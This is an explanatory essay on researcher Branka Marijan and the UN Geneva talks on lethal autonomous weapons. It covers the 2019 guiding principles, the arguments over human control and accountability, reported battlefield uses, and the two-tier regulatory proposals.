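# Branka Marijan on the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons

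## Branka Marijan and the Geneva talks

Branka Marijan is a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares, a peace research institute in Waterloo, Ontario, where she leads its work on new military and security technologies. Since at least 2017 she has followed the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. She attends as a member of civil society, so she can talk to the diplomats but has no part in their decisions. In essays and interviews she has described how the talks work and argued that states need to agree on rules. By late 2025, after more than a decade of meetings, the talks had not produced a treaty.

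### The convention and the weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, or "high contracting parties" in UN language. The convention's main text contains only general provisions. The restrictions are in attached protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols. The parties can add a protocol to cover a new weapon if none of them objects.

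Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon pre-emptively. The protocol came out of a group of governmental experts, as Wareham (2018) pointed out in *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in 2013 and wants a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons.

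An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, defines it in nearly those words, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The definition excludes a drone whose pilot picks the target on a screen and fires.

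Many real weapons are harder to classify. Marijan's essay *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, published by Project Ploughshares in late 2025, opens with the Ukrainian attack of 1 June that year, when 117 drones struck air bases deep inside Russia. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could keep tracking and strike by itself, even if jamming had cut the link to its operator. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how much of the "selecting" a machine must do to qualify.

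Governments differ widely on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In October 2017 the United Kingdom told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that such weapons "do not and may never exist". A government that defines the weapon so narrowly has little reason to hurry to regulate it, which is partly why the talks have spent so much time on definitions.

### From informal meetings to a standing group

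In 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Ninety states attended the second, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. At the end of 2016 the parties made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Any party may attend, and despite the group's name, most of the people who speak are diplomats reading out national positions.

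The parties had planned two weeks of meetings for the group in 2017, its first year, but held only one because some states had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the money, had paid nothing since 2010. It settled its debt later in the year, and 86 countries finally met from 13 to 17 November.

The group met twice a year in 2018 and 2019, and in November 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The pandemic then disrupted the talks. In *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons* (2021), Marijan counted only one week of talks in 2020, partly online, and reported that people were already asking whether another forum should take over. The group held three sessions in 2021, the last just before that December's Review Conference, and two each in 2022 and 2023.

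In 2023 the parties gave the group a more ambitious mandate, to formulate by consensus elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group could draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Delegates were still working through the chair's draft in March 2026, Varella (2026) reported for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. One session remained before the mandate ran out, and a Review Conference was due in November.

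### What an observer can do

Non-governmental organisations may attend the GGE and ask to speak. In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and four of its founding members made statements in the general debate. Project Ploughshares was not one of the four, having joined the coalition in 2015, two years after its launch. Wareham (2019) addressed a consultation in June 2019 on behalf of 112 organisations. In *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she told the chair that the turnout of more than 50 states showed strong interest in an outcome after six years of talks.

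Observers also work outside the formal sessions. They hold briefings, hand out reports and meet delegations individually. During the same two weeks in November, campaign representatives met with Russia, the United States and a dozen others. Wareham notes that only states may submit working papers, and observers have no say when the group adopts its report. An observer who wants a sentence in the final text has to persuade a government to propose it, and the proposal can still fail if another government objects.

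Marijan's colleague Kianna Low-A-Chee writes in the Winter 2025 issue of *The Ploughshares Monitor*, Project Ploughshares' quarterly, that diplomats rotate out of their posts while the campaigners observing the talks stay. As a result, the campaigners are often the ones who remember what happened five years ago. Low-A-Chee adds that campaigners already have limited access, and that several states question civil society's place in arms-control debates or try to curtail it.

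### Marijan and Project Ploughshares

Project Ploughshares, founded in 1976, is the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches. For most of its history it worked on nuclear weapons, the arms trade and the causes of war. Marijan joined in 2015, the same year the institute joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Exploring how emerging technologies affect war and peace* (2021), an interview in the institute's quarterly, she recalls looking across its programmes and finding that new technology was changing the problems in all of them. She built up a programme on the subject.

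Marijan has a doctorate from the Balsillie School of International Affairs, where she studied peacebuilding in Bosnia-Herzegovina and Northern Ireland, and she describes herself as a civilian survivor of war. Her research led her to believe that agreements made at the top tend to fail without support from below. She applies this view to weapons, arguing that national laws and codes of conduct for the people who build the systems matter as well as treaties. She also lectures at the University of Toronto's Munk School.

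Canada's Department of National Defence gave a grant for Marijan's research on the responsible military use of AI, which compared the policies of the United States and its allies. On autonomous weapons, though, she sides with the campaign against them. The campaign's delegation list for November 2017 has about three dozen names, and hers is the only one from Project Ploughshares.

### The film at lunchtime

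Marijan attended that November meeting and described it four years later in *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons*, an essay in the Winter 2021 issue of the institute's quarterly. She recalled that the meeting began like many others. The more powerful countries described weapons that choose their own targets as a concern for the distant future that did not yet need regulation.

A short film, *Slaughterbots*, was then shown at a lunchtime side event. It was made by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and is set in a fictional near future where any state, group or individual can buy tiny armed drones that seek out and kill chosen people. When the formal meeting resumed, Marijan "sensed a shift in the mood of the room". Delegates who had called the problem remote sounded less strident to her.

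Marijan reports that the author and analyst Paul Scharre dismissed the film for playing up unlikely scenarios. He was criticizing the film as a forecast, which doesn't contradict her observation, since an improbable film can still unsettle an audience.

She replies to it, in effect, by listing later events. UN experts reported that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted down troops in Libya. A robotic machine gun helped to kill an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020. Someone tried to assassinate the Iraqi prime minister with modified consumer drones. Marijan acknowledges that experts disputed whether the Kargu-2 had acted autonomously, that people were involved in aiming the gun, and that the consumer drones were apparently pre-programmed. None of the three is the cheap, mass-market weapon shown in the film, so her closing claim that the *Slaughterbots* future "is already here" goes further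 than her examples support.

Wareham's report on the same meetings allows a partial check on the change of mood. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, showed the film, which lasts just under eight minutes, on Monday 13 November, the opening day. Other speakers at the event presented open letters from Australian and Canadian AI experts, two new reports on autonomy in weapons and a briefing note on human control. If the event changed the delegates' mood, the cause may have been one of these presentations rather than the film.

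The format of the meeting also changed over lunch. National statements had filled the morning, and in the afternoon the delegates listened to a panel of invited technologists. One of them, Sean Legassick, affirmed that the AI company DeepMind supported a ban, and two speakers thought that inspectors could verify a ban much as they do for chemical weapons. The afternoon would probably have seemed less strident with or without the film.

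Countries' formal positions barely changed. Three countries called for a ban for the first time that week, but Brazil and Iraq did so in Monday morning's general debate, presumably before anyone had seen the film. Uganda followed towards the end of the week. On Thursday, China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States still opposed any action at this stage. Wareham credits the film with much of the press coverage, which ran to at least 369 articles, but mentions no effect on the delegates, which the campaign would have had every reason to report if it had been obvious.

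Marijan could still be right, because she was writing about tone, and a delegation can soften its tone while its instructions from home stay the same. Her account is decent evidence of how the day felt to an attentive person sitting with the campaign, but it is weak evidence that the film caused the change, and it doesn't show whether any government thought differently afterwards. She wrote it four years later, as a member of the delegation that had put on the event, in an essay arguing that the talks had "evolved in important ways". The UN made audio recordings of the sessions, so someone could compare the Monday morning with the rest of the week.

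### Side events and formal sessions

In the 2017 story, something said over lunch reaches the official meeting. By late 2025 Marijan thought this hardly ever happened. In *The Machines Aren't Waiting* she describes side events where experts and officials have substantive debates about what the technology can and cannot do, but adds that "little of that candour ever reaches the official proceedings". In the formal sessions, by her account, diplomats draft reports, praise the chair and thank one another for their constructive spirit.

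The contrast is plausible, because a statement in the formal session commits a government and goes on the record, while a remark at a side event usually does neither. But Marijan is generalising from the meetings she attended, and there were some counter-examples in 2017. When a panellist claimed in the formal session that autonomous weapons would do less harm to civilians, Egypt and Sierra Leone immediately challenged the claim. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected to attempts to confine the discussion to future technology. The official meetings seem to have been livelier when delegates could argue with outside experts than when they were discussing the wording of a report that everyone had to accept.

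### Her writing on the subject

Marijan's first short pieces for the institute appeared in the months around that meeting. Project Ploughshares published "On Elon Musk, AI and killer robots" in October 2017 and "Should you worry about Killer Robots?" in April 2018, less than a week after the GGE's second session.

Marijan explains her views more fully in an interview with the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank, titled *Overcoming the Challenges of Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The interview is undated. She mentions recent remote discussions among states, a US-led "AI Partnership for Defense" of about thirteen countries, and a recent warning from the Red Cross that existing law was not sufficient. The Red Cross called for new binding rules in May 2021, and she does not mention the sessions that restarted that August, so the best guess is mid-2021, though 2020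 is possible.

The interviewer first asked whether autonomous weapons could make war more ethical, and Marijan said no. She argued that armies have often used precise weapons carelessly, and that precision doesn't make a target legitimate. She wanted people to keep making the decisions over human lives, because the law assigns responsibility to people and nobody could be held responsible for a choice that a machine had made largely by itself. She also wanted rules about how weapons are used, since rules about particular systems would be out of date within a few years.

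She was fairly hopeful at this point. She saw views converging on the need for human control, and she thought Canada was leaving the "wait-and-see camp" because its foreign minister had a mandate to support a ban. The hope for Canada did not last long, judging by the title of a June 2022 Project Ploughshares piece, "No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons".

The Winter 2021 essay with the *Slaughterbots* story came next. Its main proposal is to sort weapons by risk and regulate each group accordingly. Marijan then wrote for wider audiences. In *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation*, published in *Scientific American*, Marijan (2022) warned that such weapons are prone to error and could hit the wrong targets. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police officers kill with robots in limited circumstances. In *Allowing Killer Robots for Law Enforcement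 Would Be a Historic Mistake*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, another Canadian think tank, Marijan (2023) took the vote as a sign that the question had spread beyond warfare. The CCW could do little about that, because it applies to armed conflict.

In May 2024 Project Ploughshares made a submission on autonomous weapons in the institute's name. Marijan's next long essay on the talks was *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, which the contents page of the Winter 2025 issue credits to her. It has one error, a reference to a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. States negotiated a separate treaty on those weapons outside the convention.

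Marijan is much less patient with the talks in the essay than in the interview about four years earlier. She still credits the CCW with bringing states to a shared two-tier approach that would ban some weapons and regulate others. But she now says the forum "has likely exhausted its usefulness", and she told governments that in 2026 they would have to choose between staying with it, moving the talks elsewhere and making do with voluntary pledges. In May 2026, six months before that choice, the technology site The Verge drew on an interview with her for an article.

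## The 2019 guiding principles and the case for binding law

The eleven guiding principles came about because states failed to agree on anything stronger. When the GGE met at the end of August 2018, many states wanted it to recommend a legally binding instrument, or at least a political declaration, which is a public commitment without legal force. The group rejected both. According to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part as an observer, the session ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning. Delegates left with the same mandate and a list of ten "possible guiding principles". Two days later, Wareham pointed out that the language wasn't binding and said it was time to lay down some rules, Fox Business reported.

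The group had only seven formal days in 2019, so its chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three informal ones. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's SIPRI chapter, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the delegates dropped the word "possible" from the list of guiding principles and added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines.

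Most states wanted to keep the term "human control", but Australia and the United States objected that it could mean contradictory things. The Americans preferred "human judgement", the Pentagon's own wording. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report at American insistence, and Brazil and Costa Rica complained. The August session lasted until 3:08 on its last night. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, called the content of the resulting report disappointing.

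In November the CCW parties endorsed the principles by consensus. LeGrone reported in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* that the parties could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument.

### What the principles cover

The principles carry the letters (a) to (k). Grouped by subject, they come to this:

| Subject | Principles | What the parties accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | (a), (h) | International humanitarian law applies in full; states should consider how new technology might help them comply with it |
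| Human responsibility | (b), (c), (d) | People stay responsible, because accountability cannot pass to a machine; human–machine interaction should ensure lawful use; weapons operate within a chain of command |
| Reviews and testing | (e), (g) | States determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and assess and reduce risks as they design and test it |
| Safeguards | (f) | States consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorist groups get hold of the weapons |
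| Civilian technology | (j) | Talks and rules should not hold back peaceful uses |
| The talks themselves | (i), (k) | Policy should not treat machines as if they were people; the CCW is an appropriate framework |

None of the eleven guiding principles prohibits anything. Principle (e) comes closest, but it only repeats an existing duty from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of that protocol requires each state to check for itself whether its new weapons are lawful.

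The text also does not define lethal autonomous weapons, and refers throughout to technologies "in the area of" such weapons. The delegates had tried to define them. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru thought this too restrictive. Late one night in August, Russia repeatedly insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of these weapons.

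The word "control" appears once in the eleven principles, in a phrase about the military chain of "command and control". Principle (c) comes closest to a standard for human control. Under it, the interaction between people and a weapon "may take various forms" at various stages of the weapon's life, and "a range of factors should be considered" in deciding how much of it is necessary. One government could read that as requiring an operator to approve every strike, while another could read it as requiring engineers to test the software thoroughly before anyone launches the weapon to operate on its own. All eleven principles are also "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state could accept them without giving up any options.

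### Achievement or placeholder

In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), published on the day of the agreement, Heiko Maas hailed the first "broad international consensus on red lines", though it is hard to identify a red line in the principles. A later page from the same office, announcing a forum in Berlin, called the principles "binding", which they are not.

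The International Committee of the Red Cross was more measured. In its statement to the November meeting, it welcomed the year's progress and singled out the added principle on human–machine interaction (ICRC 2019). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin also saw real progress, because states had come to agree that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited. That is a fair point in the principles' favour, since some governments had at first treated the whole subject as premature.

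The most detailed criticism came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the rule on weapons reviews. Its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written by Richard Moyes, goes through the text paragraph by paragraph. Moyes thought that principle (a) added nothing, since no state had ever argued that humanitarian law did not apply. By mentioning only humanitarian law, it also obscured human rights law, which governs weapons used outside armed conflict. He traced principle (h) mainly to the United States and objected to the idea of technology "upholding" compliance, because it implies that armies already comply. He noted that an armed force can always obey the law, if only by not launching the attack.

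Despite his criticisms, Moyes thought it useful to affirm that accountability cannot pass to machines, and he called principle (c) a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder". He also noticed that the principles were written as guidance for further work. France and Germany had nevertheless attached them to a political declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states. Moyes suspected that this would let the two governments claim they had delivered the promised declaration, with no change to the content.

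States have drawn conflicting conclusions from principle (a), which says that existing law applies. In its *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022), the Government of Canada concluded from it that nobody could lawfully use a fully autonomous weapon, so Canada would work towards a ban. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States had concluded from the same proposition in 2019 that no new law was necessary.

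Marijan seems to have paid the principles little attention. She was apparently in Geneva that August, since the institute later printed a photograph of the meeting credited to her. But her July 2019 preview of the session, *What's new in the world of autonomous weapons?*, does not mention the ten principles already under consideration. In it, she wrote that two days of talks were unlikely to change "the current trajectory of the stalling discussions". *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), which she published four months after the endorsement, does not mention the principles either. Two articles are limited evidence, though the omissions fit her general view that the talks had so far produced no regulation.

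Project Ploughshares was blunter in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, written after Canada's foreign minister received instructions in December 2019 to work for a ban: "Codes of conduct or principles are not enough." In October 2019, the wider Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) had described additional guiding principles as "diplomatic treading water".

### Marijan's case for a treaty

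Marijan makes her case for binding law in pieces, in texts written for different readers between 2020 and 2025. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. Decisions to kill must stay with people. She says this most plainly in the CDA Institute interview.
2. Responsibility in law attaches to people, so a weapon that operates without much human control leaves no one accountable. This is in the interview and in the 2020 article.
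3. Existing humanitarian law does not settle the matter. This is in the same two texts.
4. The weapons are already in use and will spread, including to armed groups. This is in *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* and *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.
5. Voluntary principles rarely constrain powerful states. *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports this as the argument of countries in the Global South, and calls it straightforward.

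If all five are true, there should be a rule, existing law doesn't provide it, the need is urgent, and the rule has to be binding.

### Human control and precision

Few governments openly dispute that people should decide who dies, but governments disagree about what a person must do for it to count as that person's decision. Marijan's April 2019 report on the talks, *Where does the world stand on killer robots?*, opens with a message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

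Campaigners answer with "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had been promoting since 2013. Part of its appeal, as the European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* explains, is that negotiators can discuss control without settling the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins.

Marijan takes the phrase to mean that the operator understands the decision and its consequences and is "not just pressing buttons." Her 2020 article cites a US Navy test in which a network of AI systems chose the target and the one human involved, a ship's commanding officer, only gave the order to fire. She writes that supporters of a ban do not accept such an "inconsequential" level of control. In the interview, she also worries that designers can build a system that nudges its user towards a particular choice, a point she credits to a University of Ottawa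 professor. She doesn't give a test that an engineer or a military lawyer could apply, such as how much time or information the operator must have.

In the 2019 talks, the United States made the serious counterargument that autonomy could make civilians safer by improving accuracy in selecting and hitting targets. If that were true, insisting on human control would lead to more civilian deaths.

Marijan answers that armies have often used precise weapons carelessly. This shows that precision isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the American claim, which is a comparison. The carelessness she describes is human, so someone who wants more autonomy could cite it too. Her argument about reliability is better. In *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons* she called current AI "brittle, biased, and immature", and warned of what might happen if facial recognition failed while choosing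 a target. Most states in the 2019 talks had similar doubts about how the weapons would perform in complex surroundings. But this objection depends on the state of the technology, and AI has improved a great deal since 2021.

Docherty (2019), speaking for Human Rights Watch, made an argument that technical progress is less likely to undermine. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and Docherty argued that weighing the two takes human judgment, which machines lack. Moyes, though an ally, thought it was a mistake to put the argument this way. The duty to weigh harm falls on people, and objecting that a machine cannot perform it implies that the duty has already passed to the machine.

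The remaining argument is the moral claim that a person should decide whether to kill, even if a machine would make fewer errors. Austria, Brazil and Mexico took roughly this position in 2019, and Marijan seems to hold it too, since she says "we do not want machines deciding whether someone should live or die". Accuracy figures could not refute this claim, but it will not persuade a government that judges weapons by how many civilians they kill.

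### Who answers for the machine

Marijan says in the interview that "there would be no accountability" for what an autonomous system does without much human control. In *Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority* (2020), her colleague Cesar Jaramillo, then the institute's executive director, listed those who might be held accountable: the coder who worked on the algorithms, the commander who deployed the weapon, and the developer of its facial recognition software.

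A military lawyer would probably say that the commander who launches a weapon is responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand, however the weapon finds its target. Principle (d) rests on the same idea. Even Moyes accepted part of it, reading the principle to mean that any gap in accountability comes from poor human management rather than from the technology itself.

Moyes then drew a distinction that preserves most of Marijan's point. An army can make a commander *accountable* simply by naming one, but that doesn't make the commander *responsible* in any reasonable sense if the institution authorised a system with so much freedom of action that nobody could foresee what it would do. He feared that armies would get used to the difference over time, until accountability and responsibility did not "really fall anywhere at all".

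Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international prosecutors, who must show intent, are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone unforeseeably killed someone after jamming cut its link to the operator. In such a case, it may be impossible to establish what the drone detected.

"No accountability" overstates the problem, because a state is still responsible for what its forces do, and a commander who launches a weapon recklessly might face a court. But there may be no individual whom the law can blame for a particular death. A treaty could help by making it unlawful to field a weapon without adequate control, whatever the outcome.

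Marijan's position may have softened here. In *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, she thinks 2026 could at most bring a framework that keeps people legally and ethically responsible for the weapons "even as their control grows thinner". This is uncomfortably close to what Moyes warned about, people being blamed for decisions they hardly made. She offers it as a forecast, not a goal, but on her earlier reasoning such a framework would not be worth much.

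### Whether existing law is enough

Everyone in Geneva agreed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether it is clear enough. In 2019, Russia and the United States argued that existing rules already cover the challenges these weapons pose, so further legal measures are unnecessary.

Canada once took a version of this view, arguing, as Marijan summarises it in her 2020 article, that weapons that make decisions on their own were already illegal and a ban was therefore redundant. This is awkward for campaigners, who have to explain why a new treaty is needed if the weapons are already unlawful. Human Rights Watch, for example, has argued that they would breach the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience where no specific treaty applies.

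Marijan argues that a new instrument would specify for states which weapons and uses are permissible. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) also argues that new law would clarify and strengthen existing law. The guiding principles are decent evidence for this, since Canada and the United States endorsed the same sentence about existing law and drew opposite conclusions from it.

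It is unclear whether weapons reviews could settle such differences. Many states in 2019 thought the reviews valuable, and the European Union and the Netherlands wanted more openness about them. Austria objected that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they don't create an international standard. A panel of scientists warned that functions built on machine learning are hard to review. The Hamburg research institute GIGA goes further and calls reviews before deployment meaningless for systems that evolve unpredictably in the field. That seems right for a weapon that keeps learning after the review, but less so for one whose software the developers have frozen.

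On balance, Marijan has the stronger argument if the claim is only that existing law leaves important questions open. That doesn't show that a treaty is the only way to settle them. Portugal proposed in 2019 that states write down together how current law applies, as they had done for private military companies in the Montreux Document of 2008. This would create no new duties, but it would at least show where states disagree.

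### From Libya to Zaporizhzhia

For several years, the best-known evidence that autonomous weapons were in use was a single passage in a 2021 UN report. In it, a panel of experts on Libya wrote that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar during a retreat from Tripoli in spring 2020.

Nobody has shown publicly that the drone chose its own targets. "Remotely engaged" would also describe a drone with a pilot. In *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons*, Marijan responds to the experts' doubts by noting that the manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's machine learning and facial recognition. The advertising is evidence of the drone's capabilities, but it doesn't show that the drone used them in Libya. A 2026 article that quotes her, *Autonomous weapons are transforming the battlefield. Ottawa wants to be ready*, still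 describes the use of the autonomous function there as a mystery. Marijan is similarly ambiguous in *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, where she writes that munitions "capable of" striking autonomously have appeared in battle.

Incidents reported in 2026 make her premise much stronger. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing the week before the Review Conference, describes two. In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the account is accurate, these were autonomous weapons by any ordinary definition. The account relies heavily on someone who makes drones for a living, although the article on Ottawa's plans also dates Ukraine's first use of a fully autonomous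 mode to 2024.

The second incident is better documented but harder to classify. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had chosen a category of target, propane tanks at a gas station, and programmed the drone to find and destroy them. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The deaths look like the result of a navigation error, which can also happen with ordinary missiles, and the drone had not selected the three people as targets. The case still shows that an army is using such weapons and that they can fail lethally.

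Marijan reports that armed groups have used drones in at least nine African countries. In the interview, she says they obtain technology by adapting commercial products, receiving weapons from friendly states or diverting legal exports. This evidence concerns drones in general, and she offers no confirmed case of an armed group using a weapon that picks its own targets. Her prediction that they will is reasonable, since a drone may need only "a few lines of code" to become more autonomous, and the chip in the Zaporizhzhia drone was on open sale. A treaty would affect these groups only indirectly, by limiting what states transfer to them.

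The use of autonomous weapons in battle makes rules more urgent but binding law harder to secure, because armies would have to give up weapons they already use. Marijan recognises this, writing in 2025 that few states would prohibit capabilities they "increasingly regard as the future of warfare".

### Voluntary rules and powerful states

The Global South countries discussed in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* have a particular reason to distrust voluntary principles. Marijan recalls a diplomat who observed, years earlier, that armies would most likely test and deploy these technologies in the Global South. States outside that group also preferred binding law. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that at the September 2020 session, states from Europe as well as Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America called a binding instrument the most appropriate outcome.

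The distrust has some basis in recent events. The United States sponsored a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 60 countries endorsed. Marijan reports that by late 2025 the current US administration had shown no sign that it intended to support the declaration.

A treaty also has a weakness, because states are free not to join. If the countries with the most advanced programmes stay out, it may bind only those with little to give up. In 2019, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a clear divide between a handful of advanced military powers and all other states. They doubted that a separate treaty process could succeed without a state willing to lead and fund it.

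Schwarz and Dorsey, two academics who favour a treaty, reply that one is possible even if some states resist, and point to the 156 states that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in November 2025. The vote is evidence that a treaty could have many members, but not that it would affect the countries outside it. Marijan cites the 1990s campaign that produced the landmine treaty as a model, but says the audience and the issues are far more challenging this time, because autonomy is now part of sensors, drones and command networks, not just a few weapons.

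Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* objects to presenting a treaty and nothing as the only options. Marijan doesn't quite do that, since in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* she finds some value in investors' guidelines, testing standards and Red Cross guidance, which she calls "the scaffolding of governance". But the premise about powerful states supports her case less than it first appears to, because a state that ignores a voluntary principle can also decline to sign a treaty. To favour the treaty, one has to think it would change how non-members behave, perhaps because their allies had joined and would refuse to operate such weapons alongside them. Canada would be an obvious test, because its forces work closely with American ones.

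## Which weapons to ban and which to regulate

Governments that want binding law still have to decide what it should forbid. Some autonomous weapons are hard to object to. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore cited the example of air defence at the GGE's last session, where threats arrive within seconds and leave a person no time to intervene meaningfully. A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would cover such air defence systems as well as drones that target people.

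The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons, or some ways of using them, and set limits and requirements for the rest.

### Where the two tiers came from

Arms-control treaties have long combined bans with regulation. Bruun's SIPRI study *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists the Chemical Weapons Convention and three of the CCW's five protocols as precedents. The protocol on mines, for example, prohibits mines that detectors cannot find and requires armies to mark and fence off others. Bruun cites two proposals from 2023 as signs of growing support for this approach to autonomous weapons: a set of draft articles from the United States and five allies, and a draft protocol from fourteen states, most of them Latin American.

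States had agreed on the name of the two-tier approach more than on its content. Bruun found four versions of it. One would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, while another would put rules on developing the weapons in the first tier and rules on using them in the second.

The version from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the closest to a standard. The ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of use.

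The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons for singling out weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because it might kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that such weapons, if developed, could end up being used in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

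The ICRC wants to limit the autonomous weapons that remain legal to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is also a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian service by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

### Sorting by risk

Marijan proposed a finer classification in her Winter 2021 essay for The Ploughshares Monitor, with four categories of weapons, from unacceptable to low risk, and a response for each. She mentioned the European Commission's proposed framework for AI as an example. Project Ploughshares took up the idea in its *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024). The submission presents the institute's position and does not carry Marijan's name, though several sentences repeat her essay almost word for word.

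| | Marijan's essay (2021) | The institute's submission (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | Anti-personnel weapons; weapons without meaningful human control | Anti-personnel weapons; autonomy in weapons of mass destruction |
| High risk (danger to civilians' health and safety) | Human control over critical functions, including selecting and engaging targets | "Demonstrable human control in time and space" |
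| Moderate risk | Rules to make the system's functioning transparent | The same, plus "clear" human control |
| Low risk | No international regulation | Voluntary best practices, plus "clear" human control |
| Weapons that fail the control test | Prohibited as unacceptable | Prohibited, by the standard of their category |
| Targeting decision-support software | Not covered | An evaluation of accountability for targeting decisions |

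Both texts say "anti-personnel weapons" without the word "autonomous". Taken literally that would ban rifles, but the context makes the meaning clear.

The low-risk category changed most. In the essay, a government could escape international rules altogether by getting a weapon classed as low risk. The submission proposes voluntary practices for low-risk systems, but it also says that human control over them must be clear, and that states should prohibit any system that fails the requirement for its category. This closes the loophole, because a low-risk weapon could still be illegal, but the wording is a bit muddled because it also calls the practices voluntary.

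The essay follows the analyst Zachary Kallenborn in placing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the unacceptable category. It says that existing agreements already prohibit them, and the submission repeats this. That claim is wrong in practice for nuclear weapons, because the treaty banning them binds only the states that have joined, and no nuclear-armed state has. The submission's separate proposal to ban autonomy in such weapons would therefore matter a good deal if nuclear powers accepted it.

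The essay asks for human control over how high-risk autonomous weapons select and engage targets, but an autonomous weapon is by definition one that does both without further human intervention. On a strict reading, no autonomous weapon could meet this standard, so the high-risk category would be a second list of banned weapons. The submission's phrase "in time and space" allows a looser reading, in which a commander could control a weapon by fixing in advance where and for how long it operates. The submission doesn't say whether that would be enough control.

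Only the submission deals with decision-support software, which proposes targets for a person to approve. Such software is not an autonomous weapon if the person really decides. But someone who approves every suggestion has no more control than the naval officer in Marijan's 2020 article, who only gave the order to fire. The submission rightly raises the issue but doesn't specify who would evaluate accountability or whether they would do so before or after an attack.

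### What the rolling text would prohibit

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced the rolling text in 2024. In a working paper submitted to the CCW (2025), supportive states described the text as following the two-tier approach. It has two tiers, but its prohibitions are limited.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would ban the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also ban attacks on civilians, and any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Existing law already forbids nearly all of this. The text's most useful addition is probably that states would not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, except a minimum for training and developing countermeasures.

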